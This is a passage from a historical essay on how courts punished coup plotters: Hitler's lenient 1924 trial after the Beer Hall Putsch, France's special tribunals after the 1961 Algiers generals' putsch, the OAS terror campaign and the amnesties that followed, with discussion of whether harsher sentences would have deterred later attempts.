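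The three men's conduct in the beer hall was also embarrassing. Hitler took them into a side room at gunpoint and, with Ludendorff's help, got them to agree to join his government. Kahr then went back on stage, accepted the post of regent and shook Hitler's hand while Hitler's men arrested the Bavarian premier. After Hitler left the building, Ludendorff let the three go. During the night they turned against the coup.

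Kahr said afterwards that he had only been pretending to support Hitler from the start. Hinterberger thinks there are strong grounds for believing this, partly because an official who did not much like Kahr confirmed it. But he gives Kahr little of the credit for defeating the putsch. Officers had alerted the army and the police before they heard from Kahr, and one of Kahr's own friends in the cabinet thought after a telephone call that night that Kahr had gone over to Hitler.

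Bavaria chose to try Hitler and Ludendorff in a People's Court, a type of special court that its revolutionary government had set up in November 1918 to stop looting and protect the revolution. These courts later tried supporters of the council republic, and Hitler's trial was their last. According to Koch, they passed about 31,000 judgments in five and a half years. They allowed no appeals, gave the defence little time to prepare, and let the police or prosecutors order searches and detention without a judge. Most legal authorities of the day, including the Reichsgericht, considered them constitutional, but most scholars now disagree.

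These rules had made the People's Courts dangerous for defendants on the left. In 1924 the ban on appeals protected the putschists, because no higher court could correct a lenient verdict or a plain mistake of law, even if the judges sympathised with the accused.

The State Court in Leipzig would probably have imposed a heavier sentence than the Munich court did. The historian Gotthard Jasper, in a 1982 passage that tutory's *Beer Hall Putsch* reproduces as teaching material, writes that it would have done so without question, and that the sentence would probably have been served in a penitentiary. He may be too confident, since in 1924 the State Court gave members of Organisation Consul only a few months each. But those men faced a lesser charge, and the State Court had no Bavarian government to protect.

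### Hitler's use of the courtroom

The trial began on 26 February 1924, two days after Kahr gave up his post as commissioner, and took 24 days of hearings. Georg Neithardt presided and, according to German History in Documents and Images, did little to hide his sympathy for the ten defendants. Hitler spoke for about three and a half hours on the first day and for about two at the end of the trial.

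Koch describes the tone as collegial. Hitler lectured the court on world politics, called himself an "absolute antisemite" and repeated the legend that treacherous politicians, not the enemy, had defeated the German army in 1918. Neithardt rarely interrupted, though he did when Hitler accused President Ebert of treason. When Hitler became too loud, Neithardt good-humouredly asked him to speak a little more quietly because everyone could hear him very well. The prosecutor, Stenglein, praised Hitler in his closing speech as a highly gifted man who had worked his way up from a modest background and deserved respect.

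Hitler claimed that Kahr, Lossow and Seißer had been plotting with him for months, a defence that did not require him to deny the coup. In a defence speech that Schools History reprints in English, the speaker complains that the three had pushed the putschists into the coup, and that Kahr should have been honourable enough to say that he meant something different by a march on Berlin. The defence was effective because part of it was true. To answer it properly, the prosecution would have had to set out what Kahr and his colleagues had been planning, which Bavaria wanted to avoid. The three men appeared in court only as witnesses.

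Unlike Kapp's men, who had played down their roles when tried at Leipzig, Hitler presented his putsch as the act of a patriot betrayed by more cautious men.

The trial mainly gained Hitler an audience outside Bavaria, though it is hard to say how much support it won him. Koch writes that it made a local demagogue known throughout Germany. In the Bavarian election of 1924, a bloc of racial nationalists that stood in for the banned NSDAP won 17 per cent of the vote, and 34 per cent in Munich. But much of this support predated the trial. Immediately after the putsch, as Kahr recalled, crowds in Munich tore down Kahr's posters and sang Hitler's song in the streets. The effect of the publicity also wore off, since the NSDAP won only 2.6 per cent in the national election of 1928.

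Neithardt could have kept the hearings open and still made Hitler address the charge, so these failings are not a reason to hold trials in secret. Secrecy would have suited Kahr well.

### The charges and the verdict

The ten men stood trial for high treason. Their followers had also committed acts that were much harder to present as political. They had wrecked the offices of a Social Democratic newspaper and dragged Jews from their homes as hostages. Hinterberger describes how Rudolf Hess and his men drove two captured ministers around the countryside, stopping at woods to test whether the trees would bear the ministers' weight. Four policemen had died. *Beer Hall Putsch trial* reports that the authorities dealt with the theft of banknotes and other acts in separate proceedings, and that Hess was sentenced in a smaller second trial.

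This separation helped the leaders. The judges justified their leniency by saying that the defendants had acted from a purely patriotic spirit and the noblest selfless will, and they would have had difficulty saying that about a kidnapping or a bank robbery.

On 1 April the court gave its verdict, which German History in Documents and Images' *Hitler’s Speech at the Putsch Trial* sets out in detail:

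| Defendants | Verdict | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Hitler, Weber, Kriebel, Pöhner | High treason | Five years, 200 gold marks, parole possible after six months |
| Brückner, Röhm, Pernet, Wagner, Frick | Aiding high treason | Fifteen months, 100 gold marks, immediate parole |
| Ludendorff | Acquitted | None |

Ludendorff had helped win over Kahr in the beer hall, accepted command of the army in Hitler's government and proposed the march. DBNL's *Mild vonnis voor Hitler*, a Dutch chronicle, notes that seriously incriminating evidence against him came out during the trial. He had now taken part in two attempts to overthrow the republic within four years, and no court had convicted him. UPI (1924) reported that soldiers with rifles and hand grenades were breaking up every gathering of two or more people outside, and that people greeted the news of his acquittal with enthusiasm. The authorities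 evidently feared unrest, and the judges may have too.

Hitler, like Jagow, received the minimum sentence of five years' fortress confinement. According to Jasper, the lay judges would have forced an acquittal if the professional judges had not promised early release. If he is right, the professional judges look somewhat better, but there is also more reason to think that the choice of court had already settled most of the outcome.

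### Deportation, probation and release

Hitler was still an Austrian citizen, and the Law for the Protection of the Republic required courts to expel foreigners convicted under it. In his closing words, Hitler asked the judges only to let him stay. They agreed, reasoning that the rule's purpose excluded a man who thought and felt as German as Hitler, had volunteered for the German army and served four and a half years, and had been decorated for bravery. The statute contained no such exception. Koch quotes Alexander zu Dohna, a leading criminal lawyer of the time, who wrote that this was no longer justice but arbitrariness.

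The early release is more complicated legally. Hitler was already on probation for his part in breaking up an opponent's meeting in 1921. Some later writers, including Otto Gritschneder, have argued that the court therefore had no right to give him probation again. Koch replies that they confuse suspending a whole sentence, which lets the offender avoid prison altogether, with suspending the remainder after the offender has served part of it. German law for adults did not provide for the first kind of suspension until 1953, and the Munich court had proposed the second kind for Hitler.

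Even if Koch is right about the law, the earlier probation matters as evidence about Hitler. He had received a second chance and used it to attempt a coup. He showed no remorse in court and spent the five-week trial explaining why he had been right. For this reason, Koch calls the announcement of early release a grave mistake. Deciding on it at sentencing was especially odd, because the judges could not yet know how Hitler would behave in custody.

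Hitler served his time in Landsberg, west of Munich. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Putsch Participants in Landsberg Prison (1924)*, he had his own cell in a separate part of the prison and shared a living room with other putschists, where they could receive visitors unsupervised. He wrote most of the first volume of *Mein Kampf* there. The authorities released him on 20 December 1924, nearly nine months after the verdict. He had spent a little over thirteen months in custody since his arrest on 11 November 1923, less than a quarter of his sentence.

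### Would a harsher sentence have prevented 1933?

Koch writes that if the court had sent Hitler to a penitentiary for many years or for life, the Holocaust and the Second World War would most probably not have happened. This is a claim about incapacitation rather than deterrence. Some evidence suggests that the movement depended on Hitler personally. His followers split into quarrelling groups while he was in Landsberg, and he refounded the NSDAP in 1925 only after his release.

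The effect of a harsher sentence depends on which sentence one has in mind, and making Hitler serve his full five years is only a weak version of the counterfactual. The court had credited him with the time he had already spent in custody, so he would have come out in November 1928. He would have missed the party's leanest years and been free again about a year before the Depression. The party might have fallen apart without him, or he might have taken it over again just as it became useful.

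Politicians could have cut short even a life sentence. On its face, the general amnesty of 1925 covered the Munich putsch, so Hitler might have been freed after little more than a year even if a Leipzig court had sentenced him to life. Deportation might have lasted longer, because an amnesty for a foreigner's crime does not necessarily give him the right to return. But Austria would have had to accept him, and he could have kept in touch with his followers from across the border.

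Critics of the counterfactual can also point out that Hitler never attempted another armed coup against the republic and came to power by a different route. In that narrow sense, leniency did not lead to a repetition. Ziegler writes that the failure of 1923 persuaded Hitler to seek power by formally legal means. He had learned this from the police gunfire and the army's refusal to join him, and the sentence probably had little to do with it.

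Schmalzl adds that German democracy recovered quickly. The economy improved in 1924, and the Bavarian government turned against Hitler under a new premier, Heinrich Held. The world economic crisis began in 1929, more than five years after the verdict. Conservatives then tried to use the enemies of democracy for their own purposes, and in January 1933 they helped make Hitler chancellor, believing they could control him.

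These replies show that the verdict of 1924 was not enough to bring Hitler to power in 1933, but not that it was irrelevant. The Depression explains why millions of Germans were willing to vote for a radical party, but not why that party had a leader of Hitler's ability or why the conservatives had to bargain with him. Without Hitler the republic might still have given way to some other authoritarian government, since many of its elites wanted one. Koch's claim about the war and the Holocaust is therefore easier to defend than the broader claim that a harsher sentence would have saved German democracy.

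The Bavarian government had also had earlier chances to stop Hitler. Joseph Zetlmeier, who handled police matters in the interior ministry, was calling for much tougher action against the NSDAP at the beginning of 1923, ten months before the putsch. His superiors could have acted without a court, but for most of that year they still hoped to use the nationalist leagues.

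## France 1961: emergency tribunals and the purge of the army

### The unpunished revolt of 1958

Much of the leniency in France came before the coup, whereas in Germany most of it came after. The republic that the generals attacked in April 1961 had grown out of a military revolt. In May 1958 settlers who feared that Paris would give up Algeria stormed the government building in Algiers. The army took their side and demanded de Gaulle's return to power. foreignlegion.info's *1961* (2018) calls this revolt a putsch too. De Gaulle took office on 1 June and soon gave France a new constitution. He did not prosecute the officers who had helped bring him to power. He made Salan, the commander-in-chief in Algeria, his chief representative there. General Jacques Massu, who had headed the insurgents' committee, went on to command the army corps in Algiers.

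Officers could learn from 1958 that a revolt in Algiers could bring down a government in Paris, and that a successful revolt left no one in a position to punish the rebels, but they had no way yet of knowing what would happen to rebels who failed.

### The week of barricades

In September 1959 de Gaulle announced that Algerians would decide their own future. Massu criticised the policy in a German newspaper in January 1960, and the government recalled him to Paris. According to the Gendarmerie nationale's *Affaire des barricades*, his recall set off the next revolt. Joseph Ortiz, a café owner who led a far-right group, and the student leader Jean-Jacques Susini called a demonstration for 24 January. They could count on armed European reservists and the tacit support of some officers. Gendarmes advanced on the barricades with unloaded rifles, and gunmen fired on them from the surrounding buildings.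 Fourteen gendarmes and eight demonstrators died. Two paratroop regiments about 300 yards away refused to move until the shooting was over, TIME reports.

The government sent the case to the permanent armed-forces tribunal, a military court in Paris. It could do so because an ordinance of June 1960 had extended the jurisdiction of military courts to plots inside the country. *Las Jurisdicciones de Excepción en Francia*, a legal survey from 1963, remarks that France had created these measures for use against Algerian nationalists and was now using them against the European opponents of its policy.

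The trial opened on 3 November 1960 and lasted four months. Haberbusch (2024), in *Le drame d'Alger*, calls the investigation a fiasco. Investigators had difficulty identifying the gunmen and did not begin examining the site until nine days after the shooting. The defendants used the hearings to publicize their cause and spread stories, including one that drunken gendarmes had shot each other. Colonel Auguste Broizat, a paratroop commander, told the judges without apology that he had refused to fire on the crowd. The court provisionally released Pierre Lagaillarde, Ortiz's co-leader, after ten months in prison, and he fled abroad.

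The prosecutor was moderate too. *Le procès des Barricades* (1961), an article in the left-wing weekly Tribune socialiste, predicted that he would ask for the death penalty for Ortiz, but noted that this would matter little to Ortiz, who had escaped.

The trial ended on 2 or 3 March 1961, seven weeks before the putsch. TIME's *End of the Barricades* reports that the court acquitted 13 of 19 defendants and convicted six, all fugitives, though Haberbusch counts 20 accused. Ortiz was sentenced to death and Lagaillarde to ten years, but both could claim a new trial if they returned, according to *REVOLT BY SETTLERS*, a newspaper report of the time on Papers Past. A right-wing crowd in court cheered. The Marxists Internet Archive's *Principal Dates and Time Line of Algeria 1961-1962* states that the authorities then interned the acquitted men.

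In April, Colonel Jean Gardes, whom the court had acquitted, joined the generals, as did Broizat. Jean-Claude Perez, one of the internees, left his camp near Algiers on 24 April, while the putschists controlled the city. His internment depended on the government's control of Algeria. A prison in mainland France would have been out of the putschists' reach.

A harsher verdict in March would therefore have deprived the generals of a few useful men. It would probably not have stopped the coup, because none of the four generals had been a defendant. But Challe had been commander-in-chief in Algeria during the week of barricades. He had seen two regiments stand by while gendarmes died, and had little reason to think their officers had suffered for it.

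### Article 16 and the High Military Tribunal

On 22 April 1961 de Gaulle declared a state of emergency throughout mainland France. The next day he invoked Article 16 of the constitution, which lets the president take "the measures required by the circumstances" when the country's institutions face a grave and immediate threat. The president can then make laws by his signature alone. He must first consult the prime minister, the presidents of both chambers of parliament and the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which reviews laws, but he does not need their consent. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Avis du 23 avril 1961* (1961), issued within a day of de Gaulle's letter to the Council, found that the conditions for using the article were met. De Gaulle kept these powers until 29 September, five months after the coup collapsed.

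He used them to create two special courts, the High Military Tribunal on 27 April and the Military Tribunal on 3 May. Despite its name, the High Military Tribunal did not hear appeals from the other court. Both could try crimes against state security and military discipline connected with events in Algeria. The government chose the court for each case by decree and sent the most important cases to the High Military Tribunal. Once it had done so, any other court already dealing with the same facts had to give up the case.

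The High Military Tribunal had nine members:

- a senior judge of the Court of Cassation, France's highest ordinary court, as president
- the generals who headed the Legion of Honour and the Order of Liberation
- a member of the Council of State, the highest administrative court
- two senior judges from the appeal courts
- three more generals

The government named every judge by decree, so de Gaulle could pick men with a record of loyalty to him. INA's *BANC TITRE INCULPES ET TRIBUNAL* lists Generals Catroux and Ingold among the judges for the first trial, and both had joined his Free French during the Second World War. Germany, by contrast, had left the Kapp trial to judges it had inherited from the emperor.

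The procedure also favoured the prosecution. In an ordinary French criminal case an independent judge led the investigation, but in these cases the prosecutors led it themselves. They could order arrests, refuse bail and search homes, or skip the preliminary investigation altogether. An ordinary jury court needed eight of its twelve votes to convict, while the High Military Tribunal needed only a simple majority, even for a death sentence, so its five generals could have outvoted its four civilians. Article 8 of the decision that created the tribunal ruled out any appeal. The Military Tribunal was a little less harsh, since those it convicted could still appeal to the Court of Cassation.

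### Was a new court necessary?

Tribune socialiste's *C'est une vraie Justice qu'il aurait fallu* (1961), published two days before the first trial, supported severe punishment for the generals but attacked the court. It objected mainly that the government had created the tribunal after the crime and then chosen the judges by name for particular defendants. It found only one French precedent, the court at Riom, which Marshal Pétain's wartime regime had set up to try its predecessors. It warned that the generals' supporters would be able to present them as victims of a rigged trial.

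The same article partly concedes that the existing courts were unpromising. The regular military tribunal had just acquitted every barricades defendant who was present in court. A rule on the rank of judges would also have put Marshal Alphonse Juin, who had publicly opposed de Gaulle's Algerian policy, on the bench. A jury might not have given the verdict the government wanted. Earlier republics had used a High Court against plotters, but the 1958 constitution limited this court to crimes by the president and ministers. According to Tribune socialiste, the drafters ignored advice to include plots because the subject embarrassed a regime that had come out of the revolt of May 1958. If this is right, the unpunished revolt of 1958 was one reason France had no suitable court in 1961.

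The Constitutional Council offered little protection against abuse. Tribune socialiste says that the Council authorised the new tribunal, though in law it could only give an opinion. Maurice Patin, a member of the Council, helped to assess the tribunal's creation and then presided over it. The Council had to publish its opinion on whether Article 16 applied, but it did not have to publish its opinions on individual measures. The minutes of its session on the tribunal have since been published in a book, according to Theatrum Belli's review, *LIVRE : Le procès du commandant de Saint Marc*.

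The other possible check was the Council of State. *Tribune socialiste* predicted that it would find a way to avoid ruling on the court's legality. In March 1962, the Council did refuse to rule, in *Rubin de Servens*, a case in which officers challenged the Military Tribunal. It held that the president had been exercising legislative power, which it could not review.

### The trials of May to July 1961

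The first trial opened on 29 May, 33 days after Challe's surrender, whereas the court in Leipzig had taken almost 21 months to begin. The archive list in EHRI's *Mai* shows fifteen men on trial in person between 29 May and 5 July, most for a single day. On 11 July the tribunal dealt with eight absent men in one session.

The sentences that the Marxists Internet Archive gives for these defendants are:

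| Sentence | Defendants |
|---|---|
| 15 years | Generals Challe, Zeller and Bigot |
| 12 years | General Nicot |
| 10 years | Major de Saint Marc |
| 8 years | Colonels Lecomte and Masselot |
| 7 years | General Gouraud, Lieutenant Colonel de La Chapelle |
| 5 years | General Petit |
| Death, in absentia | Generals Salan, Jouhaud and Gardy; Colonels Argoud, Broizat, Gardes, Godard and Lacheroy |

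The ten men in the upper rows received a total of 102 years, compared with five years for all of Kapp's supporters. The timeline leaves out the sentences of the other five who appeared in person. It also lists a Major Vailly among those sentenced to death, bringing that total to nine, and includes men such as General Jacques Faure who were tried elsewhere or later. Totals for "the putsch trials" therefore depend on which courts and months a writer includes.

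Petit's case showed how far sympathy for the coup had spread. Until 27 April he had been head of the prime minister's military staff.

Hélie Denoix de Saint Marc stood trial on 5 June. He was second-in-command of the 1st Foreign Parachute Regiment, a Foreign Legion unit of about 1,000 men, and led it during the putsch because its commander, Colonel Guiraud, was on leave in France. The regiment took the key points of Algiers in a few hours. According to Theatrum Belli's review, Saint Marc had no part in the preparations. A few days earlier he had assured another officer over dinner that the regiment would never break the law, but he agreed to join the putsch when Challe asked him in person.

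Witnesses at Saint Marc's trial spoke mostly about his conscience. Major Morin, an old friend, had also been deported during the German occupation and had served with him in France's lost war in Indochina. Morin told the judges that Saint Marc still thought about the Vietnamese partisans he had left behind there. He said Saint Marc was troubled by the methods the army had used against terrorists in Algiers, and had faced a "terrible" decision alone and with hardly any time. A journalist recalled that Saint Marc had made armed civilians hand over their weapons as his regiment left the city.

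This defence resembles Jagow's claim of patriotism, which the Leipzig court accepted, but it helped Saint Marc less. His ten-year sentence was twice as long as Jagow's and three years longer than the one the tribunal gave General Gouraud. The judges may have thought that a major who brought a regiment did more for a coup than a general who wavered. Coup leaders need officers who will bring troops, and punishing only the leaders does nothing to discourage those officers.

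### Why Challe and Zeller escaped the death penalty

According to the publisher's summary of *Le procès du commandant de Saint Marc* (2021), a transcript with notes by General Zeller's son Bernard, Justice Minister Edmond Michelet ordered the prosecutor, Antonin Besson, to demand the death penalty for Challe and Zeller. By most accounts, Besson refused. The tribunal found mitigating circumstances and sentenced each man to fifteen years of criminal detention, a penalty French law reserved for political offenders, much as German law had used fortress confinement.

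The court was probably lenient because both men had given themselves up. Challe had ended the coup without a battle, and the only known death was that of a sergeant guarding a radio transmitter. The judges also knew that the defendants had held some of the highest posts in the armed forces, and five of the nine judges were generals themselves. Tribune socialiste suspected that de Gaulle liked his prosecutors to be severe so that he could be merciful afterwards. But in this case the mercy came from the court, against the minister's instructions, even though the government had the power to appoint the judges.

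The death sentences of 11 July are weaker evidence of the judges' severity. Under French procedure, a court that tried an absent defendant generally could not grant mitigating circumstances, and the sentence lapsed if he returned and stood trial. By July, several of the fugitives were also helping to organise the OAS, the clandestine group that used terrorism to try to keep Algeria French. A death sentence was unlikely to persuade such a man to come out of hiding, but Challe's fifteen-year sentence gave him some reason to believe that surrender could save his life.

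Tribune socialiste regretted that Challe and Zeller would not be stripped of their rank in front of assembled troops. De Gaulle had already taken their rank away by decree, so the court could not order the ceremony. The paper believed that this humiliation would have discouraged imitators most. It may have been right about officers who regarded prison as honourable, though a public ceremony might also have made martyrs of the generals.

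The paper objected more strongly to the speed of the trials. Zeller had said he would name nobody, and the paper wanted investigators to search the generals' bank accounts for financial backers before any trial began. The Leipzig prosecutors had likewise left alone the association behind the Kapp Putsch. A quick trial of the leaders shows that the state will punish them, but it may leave their supporters free to fund the next attempt.

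### The purge and the disbanded regiments

The government began purging the army without waiting for the courts. Defence Minister Pierre Messmer flew to Algiers and told Colonel Guiraud to treat the officers of the 1st Foreign Parachute Regiment as prisoners. Guiraud could keep one lieutenant per company to take the men to the Legion's headquarters at Sidi Bel Abbès, where the army would dissolve the regiment. The men left on 28 April. Papers Past's *France To Disband Foreign Legion Unit* reports that they first blew up their camp so that nobody else could use it. On 30 April the army also disbanded the 14th and 18th parachute regiments and a group of parachute commandos.

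Disbanding the regiments broke up groups of officers and soldiers who had already revolted together. Ehrhardt's officers had been free to regroup in Munich after Germany dissolved their brigade, but France arrested the regiment's officers before disbanding it. France did not disband every regiment that had supported the generals, however. The Legion's 2nd Foreign Parachute Regiment and its 1st cavalry regiment both survived.

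Totals for the people arrested or purged are much less reliable than the list of defendants at the High Military Tribunal. The Marxists Internet Archive gives a figure of over 400 military and civilian arrests in France and Algeria by 28 April. A press report in Papers Past gives more than 100 in Paris alone and says the police in Algiers were looking for some 400 civilians. General histories often give a figure of about two hundred officers, but in some this refers to officers under arrest and in others to officers who lost their commands. Early retirements and resignations are even harder to count, because an officer who left in disgust could sign the same letter as one whom the ministry had pushed out.

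The government had an interest in keeping the number of guilty officers low, because it could then leave the rest in their posts. Officers who had waited without taking a side could also consider themselves loyal. The government's spokesman in Algiers promised charges against every officer who had taken part, but a government spokesman there also said that only an "extremely small" number of the military had really backed the generals. Small Wars Journal argues that de Gaulle, his officials and later historians all played down the danger.

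The measures also reached civilian Algiers. The government reorganised the police, dissolved the city's bar association and suspended three newspapers.

### Why the army did not try again

France has had no military coup since the failed putsch of April 1961. Officers' opportunities or expectations must have changed, because the purge did not change their opinions. On 2 June, 200 captains at a camp in eastern France booed a colonel off the stage for welcoming the putsch's failure. Captains commanded companies, and these men still had decades left in their careers.

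The conscripts' refusal to follow rebel officers showed anyone planning another coup that a general could win over a colonel without getting the colonel's soldiers. In the earlier calculation, doubling the punishment lowered the threshold for q from about 0.21 to 0.11. Cutting the plotter's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers it to about 0.06. So before the first trial began, the conscripts may already have done more to deter coups than the High Military Tribunal later did.

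In May, Tribune socialiste reported that the leader of one group of loyal conscripts had gone to prison and then to a posting in the far south, and that several of his comrades had ended up in hard combat units. If the report is accurate, some officers were punishing soldiers for the disobedience that the president had asked for on television. A government that relies on its soldiers to refuse illegal orders should protect them afterwards.

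The end of the war removed the reason for a coup, but the ceasefire came only in March 1962, eleven months after the putsch, and Algeria became independent that July. Until then, French troops were still in Algeria, and many of their officers were as angry as before. No regiment rebelled during this period, even though another coup was most likely then.

The conscripts' refusal to join the putsch cannot fully explain this quiet period, because the Foreign Legion's professional soldiers had followed their officers in April and might have done so again. The loss of the 1st Foreign Parachute Regiment and the arrest of its officers explain part of it, but the two surviving Legion regiments also stayed quiet. Their remaining officers had seen the conscripts refuse and Saint Marc sentenced to ten years in prison, and it is impossible to say which influenced them more.

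The army's new nuclear role came too late to matter much in 1961, and it was not a response to the coup. On 14 April, a week before the putsch, a military weekly carried an article on a reorganisation of the defence ministry that included a new post for launching the production of nuclear weapons (reprinted on anciensmeteos.info). France's first nuclear bombers entered service in 1964. They may have helped to keep officers content later by giving the armed forces a purpose other than colonial war, but they cannot explain officers' conduct in the fourteen months after the putsch, when Algeria was still French.

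Punishment and the purge therefore probably helped prevent a second putsch, mainly by taking units and commands away from people who had already used them in the first. They worked much less well against the leaders who escaped. Salan, Jouhaud, Godard and Gardes no longer had regiments, but they were free and had friends in the army and a settler population willing to hide them.

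## France 1961–1982: OAS terrorism, special courts and amnesties

### An organisation older than the putsch

The OAS existed before the generals seized Algiers, so their defeat and trials could not have created it. Pierre Lagaillarde and Jean-Jacques Susini, two leaders of the barricades revolt, fled abroad during their trial and founded the OAS in Madrid in February 1961. According to the Marxists Internet Archive, OAS posters appeared in Algiers on 28 February. On 31 March a bomb killed the mayor of Évian, where the government was about to negotiate with the FLN, the Algerian independence movement.

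The failed putsch gave this small group of civilians a military leadership. Salan became its head, and Jouhaud took charge of the Oran region in August. Colonel Yves Godard, a former police chief in Algeria, had drawn up a structure in June, with one branch to organise the European population, one to handle propaganda, and one to gather intelligence and carry out killings. Gardes, Susini and Jean-Claude Perez, who ran the three branches, had all been defendants in the barricades trial. The leniency of that trial therefore probably helped the OAS more than it had helped the putsch, since the OAS would have needed other people for its main jobs if the authorities had locked all three men up in mainland France.

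Deserters brought the OAS weapons and skills, allowing it to carry out operations that its café owners and students could not have managed alone. In January 1962 a lieutenant went over to the OAS with his company's arms, and three days later an OAS team raided an army base outside Paris. In February the group took two aircraft from a French base near Oran and bombed an FLN camp in Morocco.

The defeat also changed the purpose of the violence. Until April 1961, supporters of French Algeria could hope the army would keep it French. Afterwards, terrorism was their main remaining option. It might wreck the negotiations, or provoke the Muslim population into reprisals that would force the army to take sides. Some members of Organisation Consul had hoped to draw in the German army in much the same way.

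### The campaign

At first the OAS mostly set off plastic explosives as warnings, including 19 in Algiers on 19 May 1961. It soon began killing the people hunting it. Between 31 May and 10 November its gunmen murdered five police commissioners, most of them specialists in fighting the OAS. They also killed the head of the Socialist party's Algiers section. In the same months the group took over television transmitters and showed how far Europeans in Algiers would obey it. At noon on 28 September, drivers followed its instructions to stop where they were, paralysing the city for half an hour. In Paris it set off 18 explosive devices on one November night.

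The killing of Muslim civilians became much worse in early 1962, as a peace agreement came closer. On 25 February the OAS killed 68 of them in retaliation for FLN attacks that had killed 23 Europeans. On 1 March two car bombs killed 23 people in a Muslim quarter of Oran.

After the ceasefire of 19 March the OAS attacked the French army itself. Its men killed soldiers in Bab el Oued, a working-class European district of Algiers, and the army besieged the district. On 26 March troops fired on a crowd of Europeans marching in support of the district, killing dozens. In May and June the OAS killed hundreds more Algerians in and around Oran and destroyed infrastructure that an independent Algeria would need.

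There is no reliable total for deaths from OAS terrorism. Historians' estimates for Algeria, which rest mainly on police counts, commonly range from about 1,600 to 2,200, and the lower figures tend to leave out the last weeks before independence. Estimates for mainland France run to several dozen and depend heavily on whether they include the June 1961 attack that derailed a Strasbourg–Paris train and killed 28 people. Writers usually attribute the attack to the OAS, but the courts never established who was responsible.

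De Gaulle was a target throughout. On 8 September 1961 a bomb went off beside the road at Pont-sur-Seine as his car passed. Police quickly caught the men who had planted it, but not the organiser, an air force lieutenant colonel named Jean Bastien-Thiry. Bastien-Thiry tried again on 22 August 1962 at Petit-Clamart, outside Paris, where gunmen fired well over a hundred rounds at the car carrying de Gaulle, his wife and his son-in-law. Several rounds hit the car, but none hit the passengers. Algeria had been independent for seven weeks, so the attack could no longer keep it French. Bastien-Thiry was an engineer who commanded no troops and had played no visible part in the putsch, so the government had no reason to investigate him during the purge of 1961.

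### Jouhaud, Salan and the end of a court

The army captured Jouhaud in Oran on 25 March 1962. The High Military Tribunal, which had already condemned him in his absence, tried him again. On 13 April it sentenced him to death, and only de Gaulle could now spare him.

A week later the authorities arrested Salan in Algiers. His lawyer, Jean-Louis Tixier-Vignancour, turned much of the trial into an examination of how de Gaulle had come to power in 1958 and what he had let the army believe. On 23 May the same tribunal that had sentenced Salan's deputy to death gave Salan life imprisonment, citing mitigating circumstances that it did not specify.

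De Gaulle abolished the tribunal within days. On 1 June he created a replacement, the Military Court of Justice, which also allowed no appeal. By most accounts he still wanted Jouhaud executed, and Prime Minister Georges Pompidou and other ministers talked him out of it. Jouhaud helped his case in early June by appealing from prison for the OAS to stop fighting. De Gaulle commuted Jouhaud's death sentence on 28 November.

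The tribunal's hand-picked judges had now disappointed the government twice, first over Challe and Zeller and then over Salan. Abolishing the tribunal put more direct pressure on judges than choosing them had, because those on the next court knew what had happened to the last one.

### The Canal ruling

De Gaulle's powers under Article 16 had expired, so he created the Military Court of Justice under a law that voters had approved in a referendum on 8 April 1962. The law's second article authorised him to take all legislative or regulatory measures "relating to the application" of the government's declarations of 19 March, which set out the Algerian peace settlement. André Canal, who led an OAS network in mainland France, and two other prisoners asked the Council of State to annul the ordinance that had created the court. The court had already sentenced Canal to death when the Council of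 State ruled on 19 October.

The ministers of justice and the armed forces argued that the Council (Conseil d'Etat) could not hear the case. The Council disagreed. It held that the voters had only let the president use his ordinary executive power, exceptionally and within limits, on subjects that normally require a law, and had not given him the power to legislate. An ordinance issued in this way was therefore still an administrative act, which the Council could review. In *Rubin de Servens*, by contrast, de Gaulle had been legislating under Article 16.

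The Council then accepted that the delegation was very broad and could cover the creation of a special court for crimes connected with Algeria. But it held that such a court could restrict the essential rights of the defence only as far as was indispensable, in the circumstances of the time, for carrying out the declarations of 19 March.

The ordinance failed that test. The Council considered the court's procedure and the exclusion of every form of appeal to be grave departures from the general principles of criminal law, and nothing in the case showed that the peace settlement had made such a court necessary. The president had therefore gone beyond what the voters had authorised, and the Council annulled the whole ordinance.

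The ruling was narrower than its fame suggests, because it did not hold that special courts were unlawful and did not consider the prisoners' other objections. The Council might well have upheld a court that allowed appeals, or one created under a differently worded delegation. The ruling came too late for Roger Degueldre, a deserter from the Foreign Legion who had led the OAS's killing squads. A firing squad had executed him on 6 July on the verdict of the Military Court of Justice, fifteen weeks before the Council ruled that the court had no legal basis.

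The government attacked the decision as an encouragement to subversion. The timing made the dispute worse, because de Gaulle was nine days away from another referendum, on electing the president by popular vote, and the Council had already objected to his procedure for it. Canal escaped execution, and the government sought to reverse the ruling through parliament, where it had a comfortable majority after the November elections. A law of 15 January 1963 declared that all ordinances issued under the April referendum had the force of law from the day of their publication. The Council could review administrative acts but not laws, so this retroactively undid the annulment and prevented the Council from reviewing the ordinances again.

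### Bastien-Thiry and the State Security Court

Parliament also created a permanent State Security Court in January 1963. Career judges sat on it beside senior officers, and defendants could appeal to the Court of Cassation on points of law. It succeeded the Military Court of Justice, which was still handling the Petit-Clamart case, so in February parliament passed another law to extend the old court until it had finished. The Marxists Internet Archive describes the State Security Court as a response to the acquittals in the barricades trial, but those came nearly two years earlier, and there were three other special courts in between.

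Bastien-Thiry admitted organising the ambush. He called de Gaulle a tyrant and claimed that the plotters had meant to capture him and try him, which is hard to reconcile with the amount of gunfire. On 4 March the court sentenced six men to death, some in their absence. De Gaulle spared two of those in custody, Alain Bougrenet de La Tocnaye and Jacques Prévost, although both had been among the roadside attackers. He did not spare Bastien-Thiry, who had given the signal but had not fired a shot himself. A firing squad executed Bastien-Thiry on 11 March.

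He was the last to be executed. Justice Minister Jean Foyer gave parliament the overall figures in a 1966 speech, reprinted in *Traces de la guerre d'Algérie* (Bouchet and Gacon, 1995). The courts had convicted 3,240 people in person and 333 in their absence. Of those present, 1,769 received custodial sentences and thirteen were sentenced to death. De Gaulle commuted nine of the death sentences, so the state executed four people for a campaign that had killed well over a thousand. Foyer thought posterity might reproach the government for being too generous.

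### The amnesties of 1962 to 1968

The first amnesties benefited the FLN and the French forces that had fought it, but not the OAS. The FLN had insisted during the peace talks that its imprisoned supporters must be free to vote on Algeria's future, and a decree of 22 March 1962 amnestied them. A second decree the same day covered crimes that soldiers and police had committed while fighting the FLN, including torture. In April the government extended both measures to mainland France, which ended any prospect of prosecuting Paris policemen for their violence against Algerian demonstrators in October 1961.

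The putschists and the OAS received clemency in stages. A law of December 1964 mainly covered Europeans who had broken the law in Algeria in response to the FLN. It excluded most acts of "subversion", the official term for the putsch and the OAS, but it let the president amnesty individuals by pardoning them. A law of June 1966 amnestied everyone who had already left prison and many of those accused of lesser offences. Foyer had calculated that it would leave 86 people in prison. The last criminal amnesty, on 31 July 1968, covered everyone.

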